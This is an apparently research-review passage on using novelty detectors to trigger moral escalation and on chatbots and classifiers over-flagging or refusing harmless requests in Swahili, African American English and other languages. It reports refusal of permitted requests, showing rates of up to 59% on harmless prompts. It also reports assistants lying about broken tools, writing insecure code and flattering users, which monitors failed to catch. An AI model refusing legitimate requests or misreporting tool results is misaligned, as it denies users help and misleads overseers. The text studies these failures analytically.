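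*Resultant* (2024) shows that subtraction improves on plain probability only if the background model gives unfamiliar inputs a higher average probability than familiar ones. That was plausible for digits on a black background, but there is no general reason to expect it of morally unfamiliar requests. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), engineers must also work out what the background statistics are and train a model on them. Random letter changes won't supply those statistics for a dialect, because a background model trained on garbled Standard English would learn nothing about how Nigerian Pidgin speakers write.

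Zhang's team used a general language model as the background model and a version fine-tuned on one specialist subject as the main model. This separated newsgroup posts from film reviews perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But the ratio of the two models' probabilities measures how much fine-tuning changed a text's probability. Zhang's team did not test mixed Hindi and English, but if it was common in the general training data and absent from the specialist data, it would probably score as unfamiliar, as in the 0.05 example.

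The ratio failed in two relevant cases. On text-message spam, it scored 0.866 with the smaller model, below the 0.960 for plain probability. The paper attributes this to the spammers' deliberate misspellings, which fit poorly with a background model of ordinary language. Short questions were also hard to judge on their own. General yes-or-no questions should have registered as unfamiliar to a system built for mathematics, but the ratio scored just 0.13 on them. Applying the ratio to the system's answer raised the score to 0.61, still not much better than guessing. People often send assistants short questions, so this is a serious limitation for a trigger that must act before any answer exists.

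### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better tuning cannot fix these problems. A novelty detector is meant to establish whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but the common methods measure something else, which causes errors that no threshold removes.

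Distance-based methods measure whether an input has unusual internal features. Li's team trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537, barely above chance. Irrelevant features also weaken detection. In larger image models, keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the dimensions that were best for one set of unfamiliar images worked badly for others, so engineers would need to know in advance what kind of novelty to look for.

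Confidence-based methods wrongly treat uncertainty about the label as uncertainty about where the input came from. A classifier can assign low confidence to a familiar photograph because it shows two objects, and high confidence to a wrong label for an object of an unknown type. Li's team found the same problem in language. When they set several confidence scores to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the scores also accepted about 95% of pairs written from image captions, which is no better than chance.

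Density-based methods estimate *p*(input), but Bayes' rule requires a ratio:

*p*(unfamiliar source | input) ∝ *p*(input | unfamiliar source) ÷ *p*(input)

A low *p*(input) doesn't show that an input came from a different source, since it may be just as improbable under every other source. Li's team give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will typically rate any given dog as 100 times more unfamiliar than any given cat. If the aim is to spot other animals, the model should count dogs and cats, not breeds.

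Most of this evidence comes from images whose labels people largely agree on, so it may not all apply to moral content. The point about missing features applies least, because a large language model has learned far more distinctions than a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Zhang's near-perfect results also suggest that detecting unfamiliar text is often easy. But scale only partly solves the problem, since even the largest image model Li's team tested left more than 5% of error that no feature-based detector could remove.

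A common question can be worded in thousands of ways, each of them rare. A detector that learns how often each wording occurs will score the brother's question about rice as unfamiliar, just as the breed model does with a dalmatian. Li's team recommend modelling a coarser description of the input that keeps only the differences that matter. The translation test attempts this for moral content by keeping what the person wants and whom it affects while discarding the dialect. Li's team warn that such a description can be hard to specify even when the goal is clear. Specifying one for moral content is even harder, because competent people disagree about which differences matter.

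But Li's objection doesn't go far enough for an escalation trigger. The brother's message may really come from a different distribution than the training data, and a detector that identified such inputs perfectly would then flag it every time. Better detection could therefore trigger needless escalation more consistently. Li's team partly anticipates this, noting that developers often want a model to handle harmless variation rather than flag it. Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can even make it worse at handling variation. When the team trained an image classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones dropped by over 10%.

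### From improbable wording to moral difficulty

The probability of a message combines how often people mean something with how often they put it that way. If each wording has one meaning,

*p*(wording) = *p*(meaning) × *p*(wording | meaning)

Suppose one message in 1,000 asks how long cooked rice keeps, and one in a million of those uses the brother's exact words. His message then has a probability of one in a billion. Suppose also that one message in ten million asks whether to make a chatbot from a dead father's messages, and one in 100 of those uses a particular plain English sentence. That message also has a probability of one in a billion. The two get the same score, although the first is rare mainly because of its wording and the second mainly because of its meaning. Averaging over tokens would change the scores but still wouldn't show how much of each message's rarity comes from its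 wording and how much from its meaning.

Even a detector that measured *p*(meaning) perfectly would fall short, because a rare question, such as the one about the melting point of rhenium, can be morally ordinary. Getting from improbable wording to a need for moral thought takes another premise:

1. The wording of this request is improbable, given the training data.
2. Requests with improbable wording are more likely than others to need moral reflection.
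3. So this request is more likely than others to need moral reflection.

The detector shows only that a prompt is unusual. Whether unusual prompts are more likely to be dangerous or morally difficult is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. Some safety researchers assume a version of this link. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats marked departures from typical safe prompts as potential threats. The assumption is plausible for attackers who disguise requests with codes or strange formatting, but that is no reason to expect hard moral questions from people who write in Pidgin.

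Feng's team provides some evidence that novelty scores are useful. Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis scores to a guard model raised the share of bad conversations it caught from 39% to 46%, with both versions set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. In the bad conversations, an AI system misbehaved in ways absent from the guard model's training data. But the second premise concerns the share of flagged requests that are difficult, which also depends on how many harmless requests the system flags.

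Suppose one request in 1,000 is difficult enough to need moral reflection, and a detector flags half of those. If it also flags 1% of ordinary requests, about one flagged request in 21 is difficult, so a flag is informative even though most flags are false alarms. Now suppose that for speakers of some dialect, the detector flags half of both the difficult and the ordinary requests. Then one flagged request in 1,000 is difficult, the same proportion as among all requests, so a flag provides no information about whether a request is difficult.

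## Tests of novelty detectors on harmless text in other languages

Feng and colleagues tested monitors that combine a guard model with a novelty detector. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, and one of the monitors flagged 98.4% of them. The experiment measured only the flags, not how a developer might respond to them, such as by blocking the answer or asking a person to review the conversation.

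### The Swahili test

MOOD tests whether monitors detect kinds of AI misbehaviour that were absent from their training. Commercial guard models are poorly suited to this test because their makers have already trained them on most known kinds. Feng's team therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out certain failures that appear in seven test sets. In some of these sets, the assistant lies about a tool that returned an error, writes insecure code or flatters the user absurdly.

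The team expected novelty detectors to flag harmless oddities, and built the Swahili set to measure how often they do. They took harmless conversations from the same source as the familiar test data and machine-translated them into Swahili. An AI judge that looked for Swahili in the training data reported it in 0.3% of conversations, and most of those reports were probably mistakes. The Swahili set is therefore close to a pure background shift, with familiar subjects in an unfamiliar language.

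Each monitor had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. With Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, as the base, the results were:

| Monitor | Bad conversations caught (average of seven sets) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and a model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
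| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |

Using Mahalanobis distance instead of perplexity raised the detection rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate on Swahili text by 87.5 points. The gain in detection is doubtful, because an appendix to the paper lists the Mahalanobis monitor's detection rate at the same threshold as 43.1%, the same as perplexity's.

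A flag from the Mahalanobis monitor is about as uninformative for Swahili conversations as in the dialect example. Even if the monitor flagged every bad Swahili conversation, it would also flag 98.4% of the harmless ones.

The same monitor, at the same threshold, caught only 1.8% of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code and 2.7% of those in which it lied about missing or broken tools. Both were new kinds of misbehaviour in familiar English. Yet the monitor flagged nearly all the text that looked unusual but posed no moral difficulty. It did better on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, where detection rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, perhaps because many jailbreaks use codes or strange framings and so also look unusual.

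In the monitor with stated uncertainty, a second model reads the conversation and estimates how certain it is about whether the assistant behaved well. A model that can read Swahili may be certain about a harmless Swahili chat, which would explain the low false alarm rate of 1.1%. The gain in detection was small and unreliable, though. Across the five other base models that the team tried, it ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.9. The paper reports Swahili results only for Gemma 2 9B, so it doesn't show whether the 1.1% would hold for other base models.

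### How the detector overrules the guard model

The guard model alone raised no alarms about Swahili, so the alarms came from adding the detector's score to its own:

combined score = guard score + *λ* × novelty score

The weight *λ* is needed because the two scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while guard scores were much smaller. If *λ* is 0.1 and the monitor flags anything above 2, a harmless English conversation with a guard score of −8 and a distance of 70 gets −8 + 7 = −1 and passes. Its Swahili translation might have the same guard score but a distance of 300. Its total would then be −8 + 30 = 22, and the monitor would flag it even though the guard model rated it as safe as the English version.

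Feng and colleagues gave the detector the largest weight, *λ*, that did not reduce the share of *familiar* bad conversations caught. They did not tune on unfamiliar data, so the detection results are a fair test. But this rule ignores false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. A smaller *λ* would presumably flag less Swahili and catch fewer failures. The 98.4% therefore depends on how the scores were weighted as well as on the Mahalanobis distance.

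### Whether 0.0% is good news

A guard model that flags no harmless Swahili may handle the language well, or it may not react to Swahili at all. The guard model also flagged 0.0% of the insecure code conversations, even though those were harmful.

Slight evidence favours the second explanation. The threshold lets the guard model flag 1% of harmless English conversations, so if it treated translations the same way, it should flag about five in 500. If each had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of no flags would be less than 1%. However, the published rates can't all be shares of 500, because 10.9% of 500 is 54.5 conversations. They would all fit a sample of 184, for example, where the chance of no flags would be about 16%.

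MOOD contains no harmful Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the guard model would catch harmful conversations in that language. This would be easy to test directly by translating the familiar bad English conversations, 90.8% of which the guard model caught, into Swahili. If it still caught about 90%, its 0.0% false alarm rate on harmless Swahili would be a sign of equal treatment. If it caught hardly any, Swahili speakers would be getting fewer false alarms only because the guard model doesn't protect them.

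### Twenty Swahili examples

Feng's team then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines "familiar" for the Mahalanobis detector. The detector's flag rate on harmless Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while its average detection rate on the seven sets stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the unusual text is harmless.

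The paper doesn't explain why just twenty examples among tens of thousands were enough. The formula for the Mahalanobis distance suggests an explanation, but this is an inference from the mathematics, not one of the team's findings.

The distance is measured in standard deviations, so small differences produce large distances in any direction where the training data hardly varied. Suppose one direction separates Swahili from English, and the training conversations have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along it because they are in English. A Swahili conversation 3 units from the centre in that direction is then 300 standard deviations away.

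Adding 20 Swahili conversations, each a distance *d* along the same direction, brings the total to *N*, so their share is *p* = 20/*N*.

1. The centre moves slightly towards Swahili, from 0 to *pd*.
2. The variance in that direction rises to at least *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², because the data now contains two separated groups.
3. A new Swahili conversation at *d* lies (1 − *p*)*d* from the new centre.
4. Its contribution to the squared distance is therefore at most

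(1 − *p*)²*d*² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²] = (1 − *p*)/*p* ≈ *N*/20

The *d* cancels out, so that direction now contributes at most about √(*N*/20) to a typical Swahili conversation's distance, however far Swahili lies from English. The paper doesn't give the number of safe conversations used to fit the detector, but it can't exceed the 85,164 in the whole training set, so the contribution is at most about 65. Contributions combine as squares, so a conversation that would otherwise have a distance of 70 ends up at no more than √(70² + 65²), or about 96, which is within the usual range of 50 to 100. In the earlier example, the combined score falls from 22 to 1.6, just under the threshold of 2.

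On this account, the repair would also be weaker when the detector is fitted to more data or the language is more varied. The cap depends on the examples' share of the data, so a detector fitted to ten million conversations would need about 2,350 Swahili examples to get the same cap. Halving the cap takes four times as many examples. The argument also assumes that Swahili conversations all differ from English ones in roughly the same direction. Twenty examples can widen at most 20 of the thousands of directions in the space. Sheng, the Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili with English and other languages, may differ in directions that the examples did not widen.

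After the repair, the false alarm rate is still more than seven times the 1% that English speakers face. Some of the improvement may be specific to the experiment, since the 20 examples presumably came from the same translation process as the test conversations.

The repair may have a drawback that the test could not detect. Widening the Swahili direction makes harmful Swahili look as familiar as harmless Swahili, which leaves the guard model to tell them apart. If the guard model's 0.0% reflects insensitivity, the repair would remove the only part of the monitor that was reacting to Swahili. The steady 44.8% does not rule this out, because it comes from the seven original test sets.

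### Natural Swahili, dialects and mixed text

Machine translation produces Swahili that is rather unlike what Swahili speakers write. The paper's sample conversation is a knock-knock joke, evidently the English one that ends "Orange you glad I didn't say banana?" The translation opens with "hodi hodi", which people call out at a door in East Africa, but the reply is a literal "who's there?" where a Swahili speaker would expect "karibu" ("welcome"). The last line asks whether the listener is glad that the speaker didn't say banana, which loses the pun because the Swahili word for orange sounds nothing like "aren't".

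Natural Swahili could score higher or lower than this. Real users write with slang, abbreviations, local names and local subjects, which a detector trained on English conversations might score as more unusual. But a model's training data may include more natural Swahili than translated jokes, which would lower the model's perplexity on natural Swahili.

Detector results are harder to predict for English dialects and text that mixes languages. Such text shares most of its vocabulary with the training data, so it should lie closer to it than Swahili does, but detectors measure distance relative to how much the training data varies. In the example above, a message halfway between English and Swahili would still be 150 standard deviations out, well past the threshold, so a detector could flag the brother's question about rice even though half its words are English. Real models may not place mixed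 messages halfway, and MOOD has no such messages to test this.

The monitors in MOOD take whole conversations as input, including the assistant's answer, and the Mahalanobis detector takes its measurement at the final token. In the Swahili set, that token is part of a Swahili answer. A trigger that runs before the assistant answers would have only the user's message as input, and might have different false alarm rates.

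### Trust the Typical

*Trust the Typical*, which Ganguly and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that their method, T3, works in more than 14 languages without retraining, although it learned what is typical from safe English text alone. If so, T3 would have solved the problem that the Swahili test exposed.

T3 uses three text encoders, each of which turns a prompt into a point in space. Around every point it draws a ball just large enough to reach the *k*-th nearest neighbour in the point's own collection, which is either the safe reference prompts or the prompts under test. It then computes four numbers for each new prompt:

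- whether the prompt falls inside any reference prompt's ball
- how many reference balls contain it, suitably scaled
- what share of the reference prompts fall inside its own ball
- whether any reference prompt does

With three encoders, this makes 12 numbers. A statistical model fitted only to the numbers for safe prompts then scores how atypical a new prompt's numbers are.

For the multilingual tests, Ganguly's team took up to 800 harmful prompts per language from each of two benchmarks, RTP-LX and XSafety. On RTP-LX, which they tested in 14 languages, the better version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 (Russian) and 0.982 (Portuguese). DuoGuard, an ordinary guard model, scored higher than T3 in English, German, Spanish, French and Chinese, but only 0.825 in Russian. The team attribute T3's stability to a geometric signature of harmful content that is the same in every language.

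According to the appendix, the 30,000 safe prompts in this comparison came from a different source, OpenAssistant, which is a general collection of conversations with an assistant. The AUROC for Hindi is therefore the chance that the detector rates a harmful Hindi prompt as less typical than a safe OpenAssistant prompt. Because the two prompts can differ in language as well as harm, a detector would score well if it recognised harm in Hindi, but also if it flagged everything in Hindi.

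Testing a monitor on harmful Swahili against harmless English can be misleading. The Mahalanobis monitor from MOOD flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili, and would probably flag a similar share of harmful Swahili. Someone who ran this test would find that it caught about 98% of the threats with a false positive rate of 1%, and might well recommend it for use in Kenya.

T3's English result counts against the worst interpretation. It scored 0.980 in English, where a difference in language can't have helped, and 0.979 in Hindi, so it responds to something besides language. That need not be harm, because RTP-LX derives from sentence openings on web pages, which read unlike requests to an assistant. A detector can also respond to both harm and language. The near-identical scores don't rule this out, because a second reason for a prompt to look atypical can't add much when it already looks atypical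 for another.

The paper also leaves unclear how much of the safe collection was in English. OpenAssistant's *oasst2*, the dataset named in the appendix, covers English, Spanish, Russian and 32 other languages, and the appendix describes no step that removed the other languages. If the team kept every language, T3's safe collection already included prompts in several of the test languages, and the results don't show transfer from English alone. If the team kept only English, the test contained no harmless prompts in other languages. Either way, the paper doesn't report how often T3 flagged harmless text in any particular language.

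T3 may do better than MOOD's Mahalanobis detector on such a test, because at least one of its encoders, BGE-M3, is multilingual, and multilingual encoders tend to place a sentence near its translations. A harmless question in Hindi might therefore land among harmless questions in English. But two of the four numbers T3 computes for each prompt depend on which other prompts are being tested with it. Among 800 Hindi prompts, a Hindi prompt has close neighbours and therefore a small ball, which is unlikely to contain any reference prompts. In a batch of mostly English traffic, its neighbours would be far away and its ball large. The same message could thus look more or less typical depending on what other users were sending. This matters because T3 did far worse without those two numbers in the team's own tests.

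### What T3's false positive rates measure

The paper's headline figures for other tests are false positive rates, such as 2.0% on a benchmark of offensive posts where DuoGuard had 75.2%. Ganguly and colleagues define this rate as the share of safe prompts a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. By that definition, the low rates would apply to safe prompts from the same general collections as the training data, and wouldn't measure how often the method flags harmless prompts in Swahili or AAE.

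The reported false positive rates seem to measure something other than false alarms on safe prompts. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and its reported rate was 4.35%. That equals 2 out of 46, but no whole number out of 250 gives it (10 gives 4.0% and 11 gives 4.4%). In another test, with 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, T3's rate was 22.17%. That equals 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives it.

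The published rates are therefore almost certainly the share of *harmful* prompts that the detector missed when the threshold accepted 95% of safe ones. This convention is common in work on image detectors, where the familiar class counts as the positive one. On this reading, T3 misses far fewer harmful prompts than its rivals. But the threshold fixed its false positive rate on safe prompts at 5% in every test, so the large reductions in the paper are not reductions in false alarms.

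This affects the test closest to spurious escalation, which produced the 22.17% figure. The team's conference poster criticises existing guard models for false alarms on "benign but unusual prompts", and the paper tests T3 on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse. But T3 had already learned what was typical from 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so the 1,500 others used in the test were no longer unusual by its standard. Like the result on the 20 Swahili conversations, this shows that a detector can learn to accept odd-looking text when its developers supply examples, but it doesn't show how T3 would treat such prompts without them.

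Two results in the paper's discussion help show what T3 responds to. In one, Ganguly's team defined "safe" as mathematics problems and tested harmless text on other subjects, including philosophy and cooking. Nearly all the detectors they tried separated the two almost perfectly. This was the intended result, since the task was to keep a system on its subject, but it confirms that such detectors readily flag harmless text that differs from their reference set. In the other, the team used pairs of similar responses from a dataset in which people had chosen the better of the two, and treated the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method performed at about the level of chance. The team attribute this to the dataset, whose supposedly safe responses contain a good deal of profanity, and "rejected" is also a loose stand-in for "harmful". But the chosen and rejected responses also looked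 alike, so T3 had no difference in appearance to detect.

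## Refusal of harmless requests in dialects, mixed languages and low-resource languages

Most AI systems rely on a classifier that scores text for harm, or on a chatbot's training to refuse certain requests, and have no novelty detector. Neither the classifier nor the training is designed to react to unfamiliar language. If either does, speakers of dialects and low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) would face false alarms even without a novelty detector.

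Tests of such systems count three outcomes. A refusal is an explicit "no". A deflection is an off-topic or incoherent answer, which usually means the model didn't understand. Missed harm is a harmful message that a classifier lets through or a chatbot answers. A change of language can make one of these more common and another rarer, so a system with a low refusal rate may still serve users poorly.

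### Toxicity classifiers and African American English

The oldest evidence concerns classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. In 2019, Sap and colleagues analysed several large datasets that developers use to train hate speech detectors. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that they found a strong but spurious correlation between features of African American English (AAE) and the label "toxic" in all of them. A classifier trained on such data will associate the dialect with abuse even when the message is harmless.

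Ghimire then tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1 on six labels. The test used tweets from a public collection in which a statistical model had estimated how likely each one was to be AAE. Ghimire kept 10,000 tweets that were more than 80% likely to be AAE and 10,000 that were more than 80% likely to be Standard American English. Their average scores were:

| Label | AAE | Standard American English | Ratio |
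|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.031 | 0.008 | 3.6 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

Ghimire calculated the share of each group that toxic-bert would flag at every threshold. The share was higher for AAE except at the extremes, where the classifier flags everything or nothing. A moderator can therefore reduce flags on AAE by raising the threshold, but no useful threshold makes the two rates equal.

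Ghimire calls these shares false positive rates, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but nobody checked this. The two groups of tweets also came from different people, so if one group swore more, its scores would be higher even if the classifier ignored dialect. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have raised the average to 0.28. Some of them probably contain swear words or reclaimed slurs, which could also explain why the gap is widest for identity hate. Many of those flags would still be false alarms, but they would be caused by particular words rather than the dialect's grammar. Testing pairs of sentences with the same meaning would separate the two causes. Ghimire's online demonstration includes such pairs, for example "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying", but the benchmark doesn't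 use them.

Two explanations for the bias differ on whether novelty plays a role. Ghimire argues that AAE is rare in the training data, so the classifier groups its unusual patterns with those of abuse. Sap's finding suggests instead that the classifier has seen enough AAE labeled "toxic" to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. A variety missing from the training data should score high on Ghimire's account, while on Sap's its absence should have no particular effect. Later results for Singlish and Swahili mostly fit Sap's account better, though they come from different kinds of model.

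Biased classifiers can also make a dialect rarer in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, who found that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE from the text used to train language models. In major datasets, as few as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents are in AAE. A perplexity-based detector built on such a model could then rate AAE as unusual partly because biased filters had removed it from the training data.

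### Dialect and stated identity

Haq and Saldías also ran their own experiment on two small open chatbot models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. They gave the models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence completion. The instruction came in six versions. Three were in standard English and began with a short biography describing the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three had no biography and were in AAE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and standard English.

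Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 of about 13,200 sentences, but only 38 of these failures were outright refusals. The others were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. They were distributed very unevenly:

| Version of the instruction | Soft refusals | Share of about 2,200 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, "Black" | 630 | 29% |
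| Biography, "White" or "Singaporean" | 848 in the two versions together | 19% on average |
| No biography, AAE | 116 | 5% |
| No biography, standard English | 95 | 4% |
| No biography, Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías counted 630 refusals when the user claimed to be Black and 116 when the user wrote in African American English (AAE) without a biography. They conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", but most of the drop comes from leaving out the biography, since the standard English version without one got even fewer refusals. AAE itself raised the refusal rate by about one percentage point, and Singlish is the only variety that clearly lowered it. The stated identity did matter, since the word "Black" raised the refusal rate by 7.5 points compared with "White" in an otherwise identical biography.

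Much of this may not be moral caution. Asking for the full prompt is a sensible reply to half a sentence, although it's odd that a biography makes this reply so much more common. The dialect was also artificial. Haq and Saldías drafted the instructions with help from a language model and checked them against descriptions of each variety, without native speakers. The AAE version contains "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which isn't grammatical in any variety. Only the instruction was in dialect, while the sentence Gemma had to complete was in standard English. So the experiment shows that a few dialect markers did little to make one small model more suspicious, but it can't show much about people who write whole messages in AAE.

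Answers were slightly more negative in tone when the instruction was in AAE or Singlish. When the prompt was about the American politician Jesse Jackson Jr., users who had stated that they were Black or Singaporean got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while the dialect versions got an answer that mentioned his 2013 conviction and time in prison. Haq and Saldías treat this as a loss of protection, though someone who wanted to know what had happened would probably prefer the more specific answer.

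A chatbot that answers a dialect speaker may still rate the dialect badly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in AAE and versions that crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. Each pair has the same intended meaning, which avoids the weakness in Ghimire's comparison. Three models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three rated the AAE versions as less articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They also tended to rate the AAE versions as ruder.

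The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. In that setting, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the gaps further for two of the three. Kondapally and colleagues measured trait ratings, so their results don't show that any model would refuse or escalate a message in AAE, but they do matter for a trigger that asks a model how aggressive a message sounds. A system that ranks a queue of messages for human review might do worse than one that scores each message alone, because ranking involves the kind of comparison that enlarged the gaps.

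### Harmless requests in African languages

For languages other than English, the most detailed figures on harmless requests come from Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*. They took 100 harmless English prompts, each of which resembles a harmful one. "Offer a guide on how to get an edge in online exams", for example, is the counterpart of a request about cheating. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts into several African languages, and a model, GPT-4.1, sorted the answers into compliance, refusal and deflection. Averaging the published rates for eight chatbots gives the following:

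| Language | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 48% | 13% |
| Swahili | 38% | 45% | 18% |
| Igbo | 34% | 41% | 24% |
| Hausa | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Amharic | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Chichewa | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| Yoruba | 29% | 33% | 38% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

People who wrote in Yoruba were less likely to get help than people who wrote in English, but not because the chatbots were more suspicious. Averaged over the six African languages, all eight chatbots refused harmless prompts less often than in English and deflected more often. Akinode and colleagues see no clear difference in refusal between English and the African languages, and the drop was tiny for some models, such as Grok 3, which went from 32% to 31%. But Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate fell from 41% to 24%, while its deflection rate rose from 12% to 39%.

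The team also tested the 100 harmful counterparts. For the same eight models, the average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 92% in English to about 74% in the African languages, while on harmless prompts it fell from 48% to 40%. The proportional drops are nearly the same, at 19% and 17%. The change of language seems to have made the chatbots less inclined to refuse in general, rather than better at recognising harmless requests.

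Newer models understand these languages better but refuse more harmless prompts in them. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, deflection of harmless prompts in the African languages fell from 27% to 17%, but refusal rose from 41% to 59%. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, deflection fell from 32% to 16%, and refusal rose from 31% to 44%. Both developers' newer models also refused more in English. Perhaps a model that can read Hausa properly applies the same refusal threshold to it as to English, even when that threshold is too strict.

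These figures are uncertain because GPT-4.1's labels matched those of native speakers only 65% of the time on a sample of 1,500 answers to harmful prompts. Agreement ranged from 80% in Swahili to 57% in Amharic. The label definitions may also be a problem. Akinode's team wrote them for harmful prompts, and a response counts as a full answer when it fulfils the prompt's "harmful intent". If GPT-4.1 used that definition for harmless prompts, it could easily have put helpful answers in the wrong category. This would inflate the refusal rates in every language, though it wouldn't obviously explain the differences between languages.

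### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers' own tests give much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a test with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% and Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01%. On claude.ai, where the models receive extra safety instructions, the rates were 1.54%, 0.55% and 0.49%.

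Akinode's team, by contrast, reports that Opus 4.8 refused 46% of harmless prompts in English. Their prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, and the two tests may also count refusals differently. A refusal rate depends on the test as much as on the model, so rates can be safely compared only between languages within one test.

Anthropic combines its seven languages into one figure, which could hide a problem in one of them. The overall rate does limit how bad the problem can be. If each language had the same number of prompts and all of Sonnet 5's refusals were in Hindi, the rate for Hindi would be 7 × 0.59%, or about 4%. For Fable 5 without a system prompt, the same calculation gives 0.07%, which is strong evidence that Fable 5 itself hardly ever refuses harmless requests in any of the seven. But these are all major languages, and the list includes no dialects or mixed languages,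 so the figures don't show how often either model refuses requests in Yoruba or AAE.

Later models seem similar. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of its recent models. A model's refusal rate doesn't include requests that separate classifiers block before the user gets an answer. The figures for Sonnet 5 come from tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

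### Identity words in English and Swahili

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to finish 4,900 sentences each in English and Swahili. They made the sentences by putting descriptions of social groups into 50 templates, such as "A … is known for" and "If a … was successful, people would think", and translated them by machine. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

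Of the 169 refusals, 104 were about race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These are almost certainly shares of the 169 refusals, because they correspond to 30, 20 and 15 refusals, while a rate over 50 templates would be a multiple of 2%. If each description appeared once in each template, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English sentences about a "Black person", or 60%. The overall refusal rate of 3.4% is therefore far lower than the rate for a few phrases.

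Zhang, Njuguna and Feng call the templates neutral and the refusals false. That is debatable, because a sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" invites a generalisation about a race. But under the translation test described earlier, the request is the same in Swahili and English, so caution is right in both languages or in neither, and the difference in refusals must be a mistake in at least one of them.

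Refusals may explain most of the gap between English and Swahili in how often GPT-5.2 produced stereotypes about race and ethnicity. Stereotypes appeared in 39% of its completions on this topic in English and 51% in Swahili. The published statistics imply about 600 of these completions in each language. If the 104 English refusals counted as free of stereotypes, leaving them out raises the English figure to about 47%.

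These results seem to conflict with TukaBench's, in which GPT-5.2 refused 68% of harmless prompts in Swahili and 72% in English. The prompts may explain the difference. TukaBench's prompts are about subjects close to fraud, hacking and other misuse, which a model that understands Swahili can recognise in that language. The sentence templates contained nothing alarming except the name of a group, and GPT-5.2 seems to have learned to be careful about particular English names for groups. Translation quality may also have contributed, since native speakers found awkward and sometimes wrong wording.

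In a similar English case from Ghimire's demonstration, the classifier toxic-bert gave a toxicity score of 0.68 to a sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.90 to the same sentence about a "Muslim guy". A threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second. Both sentences are in standard English, so a system that flagged only the second would be reacting to the familiar word "Muslim", not to unfamiliar language.

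### Guard models in ten African languages

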